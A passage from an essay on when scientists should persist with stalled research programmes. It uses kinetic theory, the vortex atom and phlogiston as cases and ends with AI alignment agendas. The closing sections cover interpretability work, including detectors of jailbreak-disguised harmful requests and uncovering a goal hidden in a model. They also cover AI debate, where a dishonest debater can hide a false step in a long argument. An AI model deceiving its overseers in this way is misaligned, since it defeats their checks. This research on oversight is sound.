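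The timing supports Clark, because Mach had raised his objection by 1872, when kinetic theory was doing well. Philosophy alone therefore cannot explain why the attacks became so much stronger in the 1890s. Boltzmann had also become more careful by then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, he stressed from the 1880s that atoms gave at best a picture or model of reality.

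Clark's verdict is less convincing for atomism as a whole. In 1874 Jacobus van 't Hoff suggested that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron, which explained why some compounds come in mirror-image forms. In the 1880s he found that dissolved substances exert a pressure that obeys the gas laws. Chemists explained why salt solutions conduct electricity by supposing that the solutions contain charged atoms, and in 1897 Thomson discovered the electron. Kinetic theory was still of some use too. When Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered argon, they measured its ratio of specific heats as close to 1.67 and concluded from the theory that its molecules are single atoms.

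### Had atoms explained anything in chemistry?

Needham (2004), in *When did atoms begin to do any explanatory work in chemistry?*, doubts that the chemical successes explained much. Dalton explained why water always contains the same proportions of hydrogen and oxygen by saying that each smallest piece of water does. For Needham, this only repeats the fact on a smaller scale. Dalton had no good account of how atoms hold together, or of why some substances form compounds while others merely mix. Van 't Hoff's tetrahedra matched the number of mirror-image forms but did not explain why those forms rotate polarised light in opposite directions. Needham argues that in the 1880s thermodynamics provided the only available explanation of chemical combination.

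Chalmers agrees that chemists had no evidence for Dalton's atoms beyond the laws of proportion themselves, and that they could use formulas without believing in atoms. But he argues that Dalton explained why substances combine in constant proportions, even though Dalton did not explain why they combine at all. In his view, a theory need not explain everything at once, and Newton was wise not to explain what causes gravity.

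Needham's standard is stricter than Lakatos's, which requires confirmed predictions but not a mechanism. Dalton predicted that when two elements form several compounds, the amounts of one that combine with a fixed amount of the other are in simple ratios, and experiments soon confirmed it. Van 't Hoff's idea implied that a sugar such as glucose, with four carbon atoms that can each be arranged in two ways, should have 2⁴ = 16 forms, and chemists eventually made them all. An opponent could accept these results and treat the atoms as a bookkeeping device. But atomists had made the predictions, so chemical atomism was making progress even if it explained less than they thought.

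### Einstein's formula for Brownian motion

By the 1890s some physicists suspected that Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water, came from the impacts of water molecules. This was hard to test because measurements of a particle's speed gave inconsistent answers. The particle's path is so jagged that its apparent speed depends on how often one records its position.

In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far a particle should drift from its starting point. He treated the particles as if they were enormous dissolved molecules, so that van 't Hoff's pressure spreads them out while the water's viscosity holds them back. From the balance between the two he derived

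x² = RTt / (3πηaN)

Here x is the typical (root-mean-square) distance a particle moves along one axis in time t, η is the viscosity of the water and a is the particle's radius. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 2 grams of hydrogen or 32 grams of oxygen. Le Moyne College's *Equal Numbers in Equal Volumes* notes that Avogadro never determined the number and that others later named it in his honour.

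For a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at 20°C, RT is 2,436 joules, η is 0.001 in standard units, a is 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres and N is 6.02 × 10²³. After one second,

x² = 2,436 / (3π × 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 6.02 × 10²³) = 8.6 × 10⁻¹³

so x is 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ metres, slightly less than the particle's own width. Because x grows with the square root of the time, the particle drifts only about eight times as far in a minute. Someone who checked its position every second would estimate a speed of 0.93 thousandths of a millimetre per second. Someone who checked every minute would get 0.12. Einstein had replaced a quantity that nobody could measure consistently with one that a patient observer could measure through a microscope.

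### Perrin's measurements

The French physicist Jean Perrin began his experiments in 1908, apparently before he knew of Einstein's paper. He made grains of nearly equal size from gamboge, a yellow resin, and counted how many floated at different heights in a thin layer of water. If the grains behaved like gas molecules, they should thin out with height as the atmosphere does, but much faster because they were heavier.

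In one series, for every 100 grains at the lowest level, Perrin counted 47 at a level 0.03 millimetres higher, 23 at 0.06 millimetres and 12 at 0.09. The number halved about every 0.03 millimetres. In an atmosphere of oxygen at the same temperature, it would halve about every 5.4 kilometres, a distance 180 million times greater. After allowing for the water's buoyancy, a grain's weight must therefore be 180 million times that of an oxygen molecule. This weight was about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams, so the molecule weighs 4.6 × 10⁻²³ grams. Dividing 32 grams by this gives 7.0 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number.

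Perrin's best value from this method was 6.8 × 10²³, in line with earlier, less direct estimates. As he pointed out, the experiment could have given almost any number. If the grains had all sunk to the bottom, N would have come out infinite, and if they had spread out evenly, it would have been zero. He also measured how far grains drifted and how much they rotated, and Einstein's formulas gave values within a few per cent of the first. He eventually listed thirteen ways of finding N, using phenomena as different as the blue of the sky, radioactivity and the charge on the electron. For example, dividing the charge needed to release 1 gram of hydrogen from water, about 96,500 coulombs, by the charge on one electron, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives 6.0 × 10²³.

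The experiments also provided the missing evidence about irreversibility. A grain that drifts upwards gains energy, which can only come from the heat of the surrounding water. The strict second law forbids this, but Boltzmann's statistical version allows it on a small scale.

Ostwald had accepted atomism by 1909. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Perrin's argument convinced him because it needed only the central assumptions of kinetic theory, without the extra ones that had weakened earlier estimates. The French physicist Pierre Duhem continued his long-standing criticism of atomism.

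### What Perrin established

Philosophers still disagree about what these results prove. Wesley Salmon argued that so many independent methods could hardly agree by chance, and that the best explanation is that they all count real molecules. Chalmers puts less weight on the number of methods than on the Brownian experiments, which he considers stronger than the rest because they tested the core of kinetic theory almost directly.

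Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science aims only to be right about what people can observe, rejected the usual conclusion from Perrin's experiments in *The Perils of Perrin in the Hands of Philosophers* (2009). He argued that before Perrin, kinetic theory contained quantities, such as the mass of a molecule, that nobody could determine by measurement. Perrin connected them to measurements and showed that different measurements gave matching values. Scientists have good reason to demand this of any theory, but in van Fraassen's view meeting the demand does not prove that molecules exist.

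The agreement was also looser than it sounds. Perrin's three Brownian values for Avogadro's number were close to one another but about 13 per cent above the modern figure of 6.02 × 10²³, which suggests that they shared some source of error and were less independent than three separate methods ought to be. Still, the discrepancy was small compared with the range of results Perrin could have got.

Whether kinetic theory recovered does not depend on who wins this dispute, because van Fraassen can accept Perrin's results as readily as Salmon can. Einstein had predicted that a particle's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the time, and he had predicted by how much. Perrin confirmed both predictions.

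### Is falling behind a rival degeneration?

Lakatos's rule about rivals partly measures who reached a result first. Under the rule, Boltzmann's 1896 derivation counts against kinetic theory, but the same derivation might have counted as progress if he had published it in 1870, before Gibbs.

The rule makes most sense when two programmes address the same problems, because a scientist then has to choose between them. Kinetic theory and thermodynamics only partly overlapped. Thermodynamics could not predict that a gas's viscosity is independent of its density, or give the size of a molecule. Scientists could work on both, as Clausius, Maxwell and Gibbs did. Gibbs's success was a good reason for a young chemist to learn thermodynamics, but it was not evidence that heat has nothing to do with molecules.

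Kinetic theory had a more serious problem that did not depend on a rival. From about 1885 to 1905 it produced few new predictions that came true, while its supporters adjusted their assumptions about forces and molecules to fit known results. It was therefore degenerating, or close to it, even though atomism kept advancing in chemistry and the study of electricity. If all of atomism counts as one programme, it did not degenerate in those years.

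Atomism's recovery is also more genuine than that of Prout's hypothesis or Newton's particles of light. Einstein and Perrin kept the claim that heat is the random motion of molecules, and they followed Maxwell and Boltzmann's plan of calculating its average effects. They did not solve the problem of specific heats, which physicists later solved with quantum theory. In that theory, a molecule can take up energy of vibration only in fixed amounts. For oxygen, the smallest amount is so large that at room temperature fewer than one molecule in two thousand has it, so the vibrations hardly affect the specific heat. Maxwell had built his theory on equal sharing of energy, which turned out to be only an approximation.

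### What the atomists' persistence contributed

Boltzmann kept working on kinetic theory through its worst years. In 1898, in the foreword to the second part of his *Lectures on Gas Theory*, he wrote that he was publishing the difficult parts so that people would not have to rediscover too much when the theory revived. This worked much as he had hoped. Einstein studied the book as a student and developed his own statistical methods before he turned to Brownian motion. In 1900 even Planck, who had seen only insurmountable obstacles in the theory, borrowed Boltzmann's way of counting arrangements to derive his radiation law.

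John James Waterston's case shows what happens when such work is not available. Waterston, a Scottish engineer teaching in India, sent the Royal Society a detailed kinetic theory in 1845. The referees rejected it, the Society kept the only copy, and Rayleigh found it in the archives in 1891. By then Clausius and Maxwell had worked out most of it again. Brush estimates that the Society's refusal to publish Waterston and an earlier pioneer, John Herapath, delayed molecular physics by a decade or two. The referees rejected a paper from a new programme because they disagreed with its premises, whereas Lakatos thought editors should refuse papers from degenerating programmes.

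Opponents and outsiders also helped. Einstein's derivation used van 't Hoff's law of dissolved substances, which came from the physical chemistry that Ostwald did so much to build. Atoms would probably have won acceptance by about 1910 even without any kinetic theorists, since physicists could also find Avogadro's number from radioactivity and the charge on the electron. But without Boltzmann's work, someone would have had to reinvent the methods of the statistical theory of heat before anyone could explain what Perrin saw.

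None of this was certain in 1900. Chalmers compares the molecule with the ether, which also had a record of confirmed predictions but was dropped by physicists within ten years. He thinks they might have dropped the molecule too, although its replacement would have had to explain the same successes. Those who stayed with kinetic theory did not know whether the molecule would last or be abandoned like the ether. But few of them had to give up anything else to stay with it, and those who also used thermodynamics would have lost little if they had been wrong.

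## What past recoveries can and cannot justify

In 1895, while other scientists were attacking Boltzmann's kinetic theory, Wilhelm Ostwald said in a lecture that science should replace its materialist picture of the world with one based on energy. MIT Technology Review's *Scientific History and the Lessons for Today's Emerging Ideas* (2012) quotes him calling this the most promising gift the old century could offer the new. By 1909 Ostwald had accepted atoms, and his energetics movement never revived. A young physicist in 1895 could have used patience as a reason to join either programme.

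The recoveries rule out dropping a theory as soon as a prediction fails. If Maxwell had done that, he would have abandoned kinetic theory when it gave the wrong specific heats for gases, before he could test its prediction about viscosity.

Rules that wait longer before abandoning a programme are harder to dismiss. A rule of dropping any programme that has gone fifteen years without a confirmed new prediction might have led scientists to abandon kinetic theory, but a rule of never giving up would have kept them working on energetics. Choosing between the two rules requires knowing how often each goes wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

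### Why famous recoveries give no rate

Lakatos and his followers mostly found their examples by starting with a theory that had succeeded and looking back at its difficult years. This method cannot show how often programmes recover, because it leaves out those that never did. Five famous recoveries could come from six programmes that got into trouble or from five hundred.

There are also fewer successes than the usual list suggests. Of the cases examined so far, only kinetic theory both came close to degenerating and recovered with its central claim intact. Looking for early versions of modern ideas inflates the list further, because people have proposed so many ideas about matter and light that some were bound to resemble the truth.

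To estimate how often research programmes recover from apparent degeneration, a historian would have to choose the programmes before looking at how they ended. For example, the historian could list every programme that physicists were discussing in 1880, judge each by its record up to then, and follow all of them for fifty years.

Lakatos's own circle accidentally provided one such test. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores in many countries had risen greatly between generations, which genetic differences could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a spectacular vindication of the environmental programme and an embarrassment for Lakatos's method. That is a little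 too strong, since a rise between generations does not settle why groups differ within one, and the encyclopedia does not say that the programme had predicted the rise. But Urbach gave his verdict before anyone knew the outcome, which makes this case better evidence than most of the famous ones.

### Programmes that never returned

In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are rings of whirling fluid in a medium that fills all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that such a ring, in a fluid without friction, can never start or stop. This would explain why atoms last for ever. The rings could also vibrate, which might explain why each element gives out light of particular colours. Thomson suggested that sodium's two yellow lines came from a pair of rings linked like a chain.

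Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, describes how little came of this. Mercury atoms weigh about 200 times as much as hydrogen atoms, so in the simplest version of the theory a mercury ring had to be about 14.1 times as wide, since 14.1² is about 200. Its volume would then be about 14.1³, or 2,800 times that of hydrogen, far from what experiments showed. The theory also had trouble with heat. Sound travels faster in a hot gas, which suggests that the molecules speed up, but a thin vortex ring slows down when it gains energy. In 1896 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald suggested that the rings might be thicker, or that atoms might be vortices shaped like balls or worms. Kragh points out that with so many shapes available, the theory could have explained any atomic weight for chlorine.

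Its supporters asked for patience, saying that the mathematics was too difficult for anyone to test the theory yet. Kelvin's friend Peter Guthrie Tait thought that working out the collision of two rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for generations. In 1883, reviewing a critic's book, Donald MacAlister wrote that the theory, then sixteen years old, was still in its infancy: "We must give it a little time." Kelvin gave it up in about 1887, after failing for years to prove that the rings were stable, and the last attempt to develop it came in 1898. Kragh calls this "abandonment by exhaustion", because no experiment had clearly refuted the theory. He thinks that by Lakatos's standard it had started to degenerate soon after it was proposed.

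Some of the work on vortex atoms proved useful elsewhere. Tait's studies of knotted vortices helped found the mathematical theory of knots, and J. J. Thomson adapted his vortex calculations for his 1904 model of the atom. Around 1960 the physicist Tony Skyrme, inspired partly by Kelvin's picture, described particles as stable twists in a field. A generous historian could call that a recovery, as people have done for Prout, but only by dropping the claim that ordinary atoms are whirls in a fluid.

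Niels Bohr's first theory of the atom had a much better start. In 1913 it implied that certain lines in the spectrum, which the astronomer Alfred Fowler had attributed to hydrogen, came from helium, and an experiment confirmed this. Fowler then objected that a constant in Bohr's formula should be exactly 4 times as large for helium as for hydrogen, but measurements gave 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, when really it and the electron circle their common centre of gravity. The hydrogen nucleus weighs 1,836 times as much as an electron and the helium nucleus 7,294 times as much, so the ratio should be

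4 × (1 + 1/1,836) / (1 + 1/7,294) = 4.0016

This correction followed from the plan and turned Fowler's objection into a success. Eleven years later Bohr's followers were patching formulas to fit the data. Within a few years most had moved to the new quantum mechanics, which several of Bohr's closest colleagues had helped to create, rather than wait longer for a recovery. Leaving was easier for them than for the vortex theorists because they had a better theory to move to. Lakatos thought it a coincidence that the rival appeared just as Bohr's programme was degenerating, and wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published in 1914.

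The ether kept its supporters longer. If the earth moves through the ether at 30 kilometres a second, light should take slightly longer to travel back and forth along the direction of motion than across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared two such paths, each about 11 metres long. Turning the apparatus through a right angle should have changed the difference between the paths by

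2 × 11 × (30 / 300,000)² = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ metres

or about 0.4 of a wavelength. The change they saw was less than a twentieth of that. FitzGerald and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz separately suggested that everything shrinks along its direction of motion by five parts in a billion, which would hide the effect. (The whole earth would shrink by about 6 centimetres.) According to Lakatos, Lorentz admitted that he could not test his version. FitzGerald's version was testable, and it failed.

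Lakatos suggested that the ether might return, citing the physicist Paul Dirac's 1951 remark that there were good reasons for postulating one. Physicists still sometimes compare empty space to an ether, but no revived ether theory has made a confirmed prediction that distinguishes it from Einstein's. Michelson, who Lakatos says stuck to the ether to the bitter end, was also fond of the vortex atom and said in 1903 that it "ought to be true even if it is not".

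These failures show that able people also argued for patience with programmes that went nowhere, and gave much the same reasons as those who turned out to be right. But the failures are hand-picked, as the recoveries are, so they can't be used to estimate how often apparently degenerating programmes recover.

### Was phlogiston dropped too soon?

The philosopher Hasok Chang, in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), gives a reason to distrust lists of failed research programmes. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier proposed instead that they combine with oxygen, and most chemists soon followed him. Chang argues that chemists should have kept both theories. Phlogiston chemists could say that metals resemble one another because they are all rich in phlogiston, whereas Lavoisier could not explain the resemblance. Lavoisier also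 made mistakes, such as thinking that all acids contain oxygen.

Chang thinks continued work on phlogiston might have led chemists sooner to the ideas of chemical energy and the electron. Phlogiston somewhat resembles electrons, since metals have loosely held electrons and give them up when they burn.

If Chang is right, a programme may fail to recover only because everyone stopped working on it. Historians who count such programmes as hopeless would then be treating a result of abandoning them as evidence that abandoning them was correct.

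Chang's account of what might have happened is speculative, however. Phlogiston theory held that metals lose something when they burn, but they gain weight, and some chemists had tried to save the theory by giving phlogiston negative weight. Scientists also discovered chemical energy and electrons without phlogiston, so dropping it at most delayed those discoveries, and nobody knows by how long. Chang's case for keeping two theories also gives no reason to prefer the older one.

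### The difference that staying makes

Even a reliable rate of recovery would not tell anyone whether to stay. What matters is how much staying raises the chance of recovery. Call the chance p₁ if people keep working on the programme and p₀ if they all leave, in which case somebody else may still revive it. If a recovery is worth V and the work costs C, staying is worthwhile when

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

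The table applies this to two imaginary programmes, using invented numbers. The unit is one researcher-year, meaning what a researcher would achieve in a year spent on something else.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery if ten people work on it for ten years | 30% | 8% |
| Chance of recovery if nobody does | 27% | 1% |
| Increase from staying | 3 points | 7 points |
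| Value of a recovery | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected gain from staying | 60 | 140 |
| Cost of staying | 100 | 100 |

Programme A is nearly four times as likely as Programme B to recover, but its researchers should leave because other people will probably revive it without them. Programme B will probably fail but is still worth working on. Outsiders partly vindicated Prout's hypothesis, so it was more like A. Kinetic theory was more like B because it needed Boltzmann's methods.

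Staying may also make a recovery happen sooner. Suppose the 2,000 comes as 20 a year for a century, and if programme A would have recovered anyway, staying makes it recover ten years sooner. That adds 0.27 × 10 × 20 = 54 to the expected gain, for a total of 114, which is just enough to justify staying.

The number of people working on a programme also matters. If two people could raise programme B's chance from 1 to 5 per cent, they would add an expected 80 at a cost of 20. The other eight would raise it only from 5 to 8 per cent, adding 60 at a cost of 80, so they should work on something else. Showing that a programme deserves some support therefore may not justify its present level of support.

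The historical cases help little with these numbers. A recovery shows that p₁ was above zero but gives no figure for p₀.

### Feyerabend and Kuhn's objection

Kuhn objected that unless Lakatos provided criteria scientists could use at the time, he had told them nothing. Feyerabend thought that Lakatos's standards could have practical force only with a time limit, and called them "verbal ornaments" without one, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But any limit looks arbitrary. If physicists had given kinetic theory fifteen years from 1885, they would have dropped it five years before Einstein's paper on Brownian motion.

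The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma. If scientists must obey Lakatos's standards, they will sometimes abandon a programme that would have recovered, which is close to the fault Lakatos found in Popper's rule. If they need not obey, the standards forbid nothing. The encyclopedia compares such standards to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them.

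Lakatos replied that his critics had confused judging a programme with telling scientists what to do. He thought scientists could persist with a programme if they admitted its poor record, but he wanted journals and funders to refuse them support.

The two halves of this reply are in tension. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos held that philosophers should not advise scientists or funders, yet telling a foundation to refuse money is advice. A scientist who needs a laboratory may have to obey it, so Lakatos's standards do have force for that scientist and may end a programme that would have recovered. Lakatos knew of Feyerabend's argument for about six years before he died. In his surviving letters to Feyerabend, he cheerfully threatens to demolish him but does not answer the argument.

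Still, Kuhn and Feyerabend asked for too much, because advice can be useful without a deadline. A bank can lend a struggling business less after each missed payment without deciding in advance when to stop. Similarly, a funder can lower its estimate of p₁ after each year without a confirmed prediction and reduce its support as the estimate falls.

This works only if a programme's past record is evidence about its future. Lakatos told Popper that he needed a principle connecting success in tests with truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos needed one too. His principle would have to be that progressive programmes are more likely to be near the truth than degenerating ones. That is plausible, but historians have not done the kind of survey needed to tell how much more likely.

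### Would Prout's followers and the atomists have survived?

If nineteenth-century editors and funders had followed Lakatos's advice, the editors would probably have rejected Dumas's proposal of quarter units in 1857 and perhaps Crookes's work on meta-elements in the 1880s. They would have had no reason to reject Stas's measurements, which counted against Prout. Scientists would have discovered isotopes at about the same time, since they did not depend on Prout's followers. The most serious loss might have been the test of Prout's hypothesis that led Lord Rayleigh to argon. But Rayleigh was wealthy and had his own laboratory, and precise measurements are useful whatever one thinks of the hypothesis.

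Kinetic theory would probably have survived too, though with more difficulty. Boltzmann had a professor's salary, needed little equipment, and published his *Lectures on Gas Theory* as a book, which journal editors could not have stopped. The method of counting arrangements that Planck borrowed in 1900 came from an 1877 paper, written when the programme was still doing well. A strict editor might have rejected Einstein's first papers on statistical physics, from 1902 to 1904, because they largely rederived results that Boltzmann and Gibbs already had. But that editor would have had to accept his 1905 paper on Brownian motion, because it made a new prediction.

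So Lakatos's refusal would have done limited damage in these two cases, mainly because the researchers could work cheaply or had other income. Researchers who depend on expensive equipment and paid assistants could not carry on in private for twenty years. Editors can also misjudge a programme, as the Royal Society's referees did with Waterston's kinetic theory.

### Patience in a person and in a community

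Scientists do not all have to make the same choice. In a footnote, Lakatos saw some merit in at least some people staying with an old programme, because a new one then has to account for everything the old one achieved. Later philosophers have used mathematical models to study how a scientific community should divide its work.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher considered scientists who can choose between a more and a less promising method. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. If all ten use the better method, they have a 60 per cent chance of success. If eight use it, the chance falls only to 55 per cent, because the last two add little. The two who leave have a 20 per cent chance with the other method. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

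1 − (0.45 × 0.80) = 0.64

so the group does better by splitting up. A chemist who simply backs the likelier method will not leave it, but an ambitious one may. With ten people sharing the credit for a 60 per cent chance, each can expect 6 per cent of a discovery. Someone who works alone on a method with a 12 per cent chance can expect twice as much. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), argued that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps to spread scientists across programmes in a useful way.

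Both models assume that scientists know roughly how likely each programme is to succeed, which is what people disagree about when a programme stalls. Kevin Zollman dropped this assumption in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). The scientists in his model start with different opinions about which of several options works best. Each tests the option they currently prefer, tells certain colleagues the results, and revises their opinion based on their own and those colleagues' results. An unlucky run of results can put everyone off the best option, and once nobody is testing it, no new evidence can correct the mistake.

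In a simplified version, doctors know that an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, but not that a new one cures 55 per cent. Four doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients and will drop it if fewer than half get better. Each has a 26 per cent chance of dropping it. If they do not compare results, all four drop it only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.26⁴), so at least one doctor nearly always goes on testing it. If they pool their forty patients and decide together, there is a 21 per cent chance that fewer than twenty get better and all four doctors drop the treatment.

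In Zollman's model, a community can do better when its members hear from fewer colleagues, or when some of them are stubborn. If they are both isolated and stubborn, however, they may go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the question. His historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most doctors gave it up after a 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomach, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s. It is disputed whether doctors would have found the answer sooner if they had communicated less.

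*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for instance when the options are nearly equal and each test provides little evidence. On easier problems, well-connected groups also find the right answer, and faster. While Zollman's isolated doctors are still working out which treatment is better, they give some patients the worse one.

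A more basic limit is that each option in the model has a fixed success rate, which scientists discover by trying it. But a research programme changes as people work on it, and its prospects can improve because of an instrument that someone built for another purpose. The model is also no help in deciding how many stalled programmes to keep going when there are hundreds and money for only a few.

The models support some variety within a community for a time, but they do not give any particular person a reason to stay with a struggling programme. Copernicus's theory had only about ten supporters by the time it reached Kepler. If a field already has a few stubborn members, urging everyone else to be patient may only keep too many people on the same programme.

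The models also don't show which neglected programmes deserve the few people available. In *The Plausibility of Research Programs*, Millman (1976) attributed to Feyerabend, Kuhn and Lakatos the view that nobody can give objective reasons for working on a particular new programme, and he objected to it. He argued that Copernicus's theory was no better than Ptolemy's by the usual criteria, but had features that gave early Copernicans good reasons to develop it. People in a stalled programme can make the same kind of argument. They might point to a prediction that better instruments could test, as the Copernicans could with parallax, or to methods that would take years to rebuild, as Boltzmann could. By contrast, FitzGerald in 1896 could only suggest more shapes for the vortices.

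## Patience with struggling alignment agendas

Supporters of the vortex atom could leave their problem to future generations of mathematicians because nobody needed the answer by a particular year. AI alignment researchers may not have that long. Interpretability, debate and agent foundations have each stalled at some point, with some researchers leaving and others staying.

### Interpretability moves away from neurons

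A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of simple units called neurons. Interpretability researchers try to use these numbers to work out how the model reaches its answers. If they succeed, people could check whether a model is deceiving them without relying on what it writes.

At first researchers studied neurons one at a time. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. With two neurons and three concepts, for instance, it could use

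cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one concept is present at a time, the two numbers together identify it. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so studying it alone would be confusing.

Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons are the wrong units to study. It turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

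x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large values of f, so most f's end up at zero. In the example above, a perfect dictionary would contain the three combinations for cat, car and tree.

### A prediction that failed

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful requests. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful directions not to depend on quirks of its training examples, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

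They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings that bypass a model's safeguards. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. For comparison, they used a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of all the activations to labelled examples.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one direction from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. A detector using about twenty directions could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. A probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost some of the relevant information.

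Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting faulty data, where the autoencoders had at first looked promising. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they admit that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win, but the improvements disappeared whenever they looked hard for a good alternative.

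Google DeepMind's team then cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, but said it might return if someone made progress on the method's main problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had spent that time making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing whether this made them more useful.

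In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey used Kuhn's terms to argue that anomalies had brought the sparse autoencoder approach to a crisis. He favoured breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations. Lakatos would not count anomalies alone as enough to show degeneration. The failed prediction about unfamiliar prompts is stronger evidence, because it was the kind of new content that was supposed to justify the programme.

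Sparse autoencoders did have some successes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) credits them with revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Researchers also used them to uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. So the programme was still making discoveries, even though it was degenerating as a way of detecting things people could already describe.

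### The return to neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence at OpenAI.

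In one famous example, an image model seemed to be storing information about cars in neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, so the model was not storing the information there. People could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the same model, InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and number of neurons, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

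In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two topics with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

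These results depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", and treats this as one idea growing new branches. If any chain of associations can make two things related, no neuron could count against the theory. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reduces this risk by testing whether short descriptions of neurons predict when the neurons will be active.

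Even if each neuron is easy to understand, there may be too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high because the largest model has many more neurons.

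The return to neurons also has not overturned the result that most damaged sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons do better than keyword searches, steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and help auditors find hidden behaviours. This is a partial recovery, with better descriptions of what neurons do but only modest evidence that the descriptions are useful.

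Work on single neurons had been largely dormant, but it revived about three years after Anthropic judged neurons the wrong unit of analysis. Much of the help came from outside the programme. Engineers had improved architectures to help networks learn, which happened to make their neurons easier to interpret, and researchers now have AI agents that can examine far more neurons than a person could.

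### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so training the systems to win will also train them to be honest.

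The idea has some mathematical support. One debater breaks a long argument into parts, and its opponent chooses the part that looks wrong. The first debater then breaks down that part, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single step that the judge can check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far harder problems this way than by checking a complete answer.

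In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, then at OpenAI, described the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can present an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is false, without either side knowing which. Suppose the debater argues that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. Its opponent may know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but it would have to find a factor to show which range is wrong, and that may be beyond any computer. A judge who checks one range at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the mistake.

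The judge cannot reject all such arguments, because a true argument can also have a thousand steps. A dishonest opponent can say it must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest opponent did earlier.

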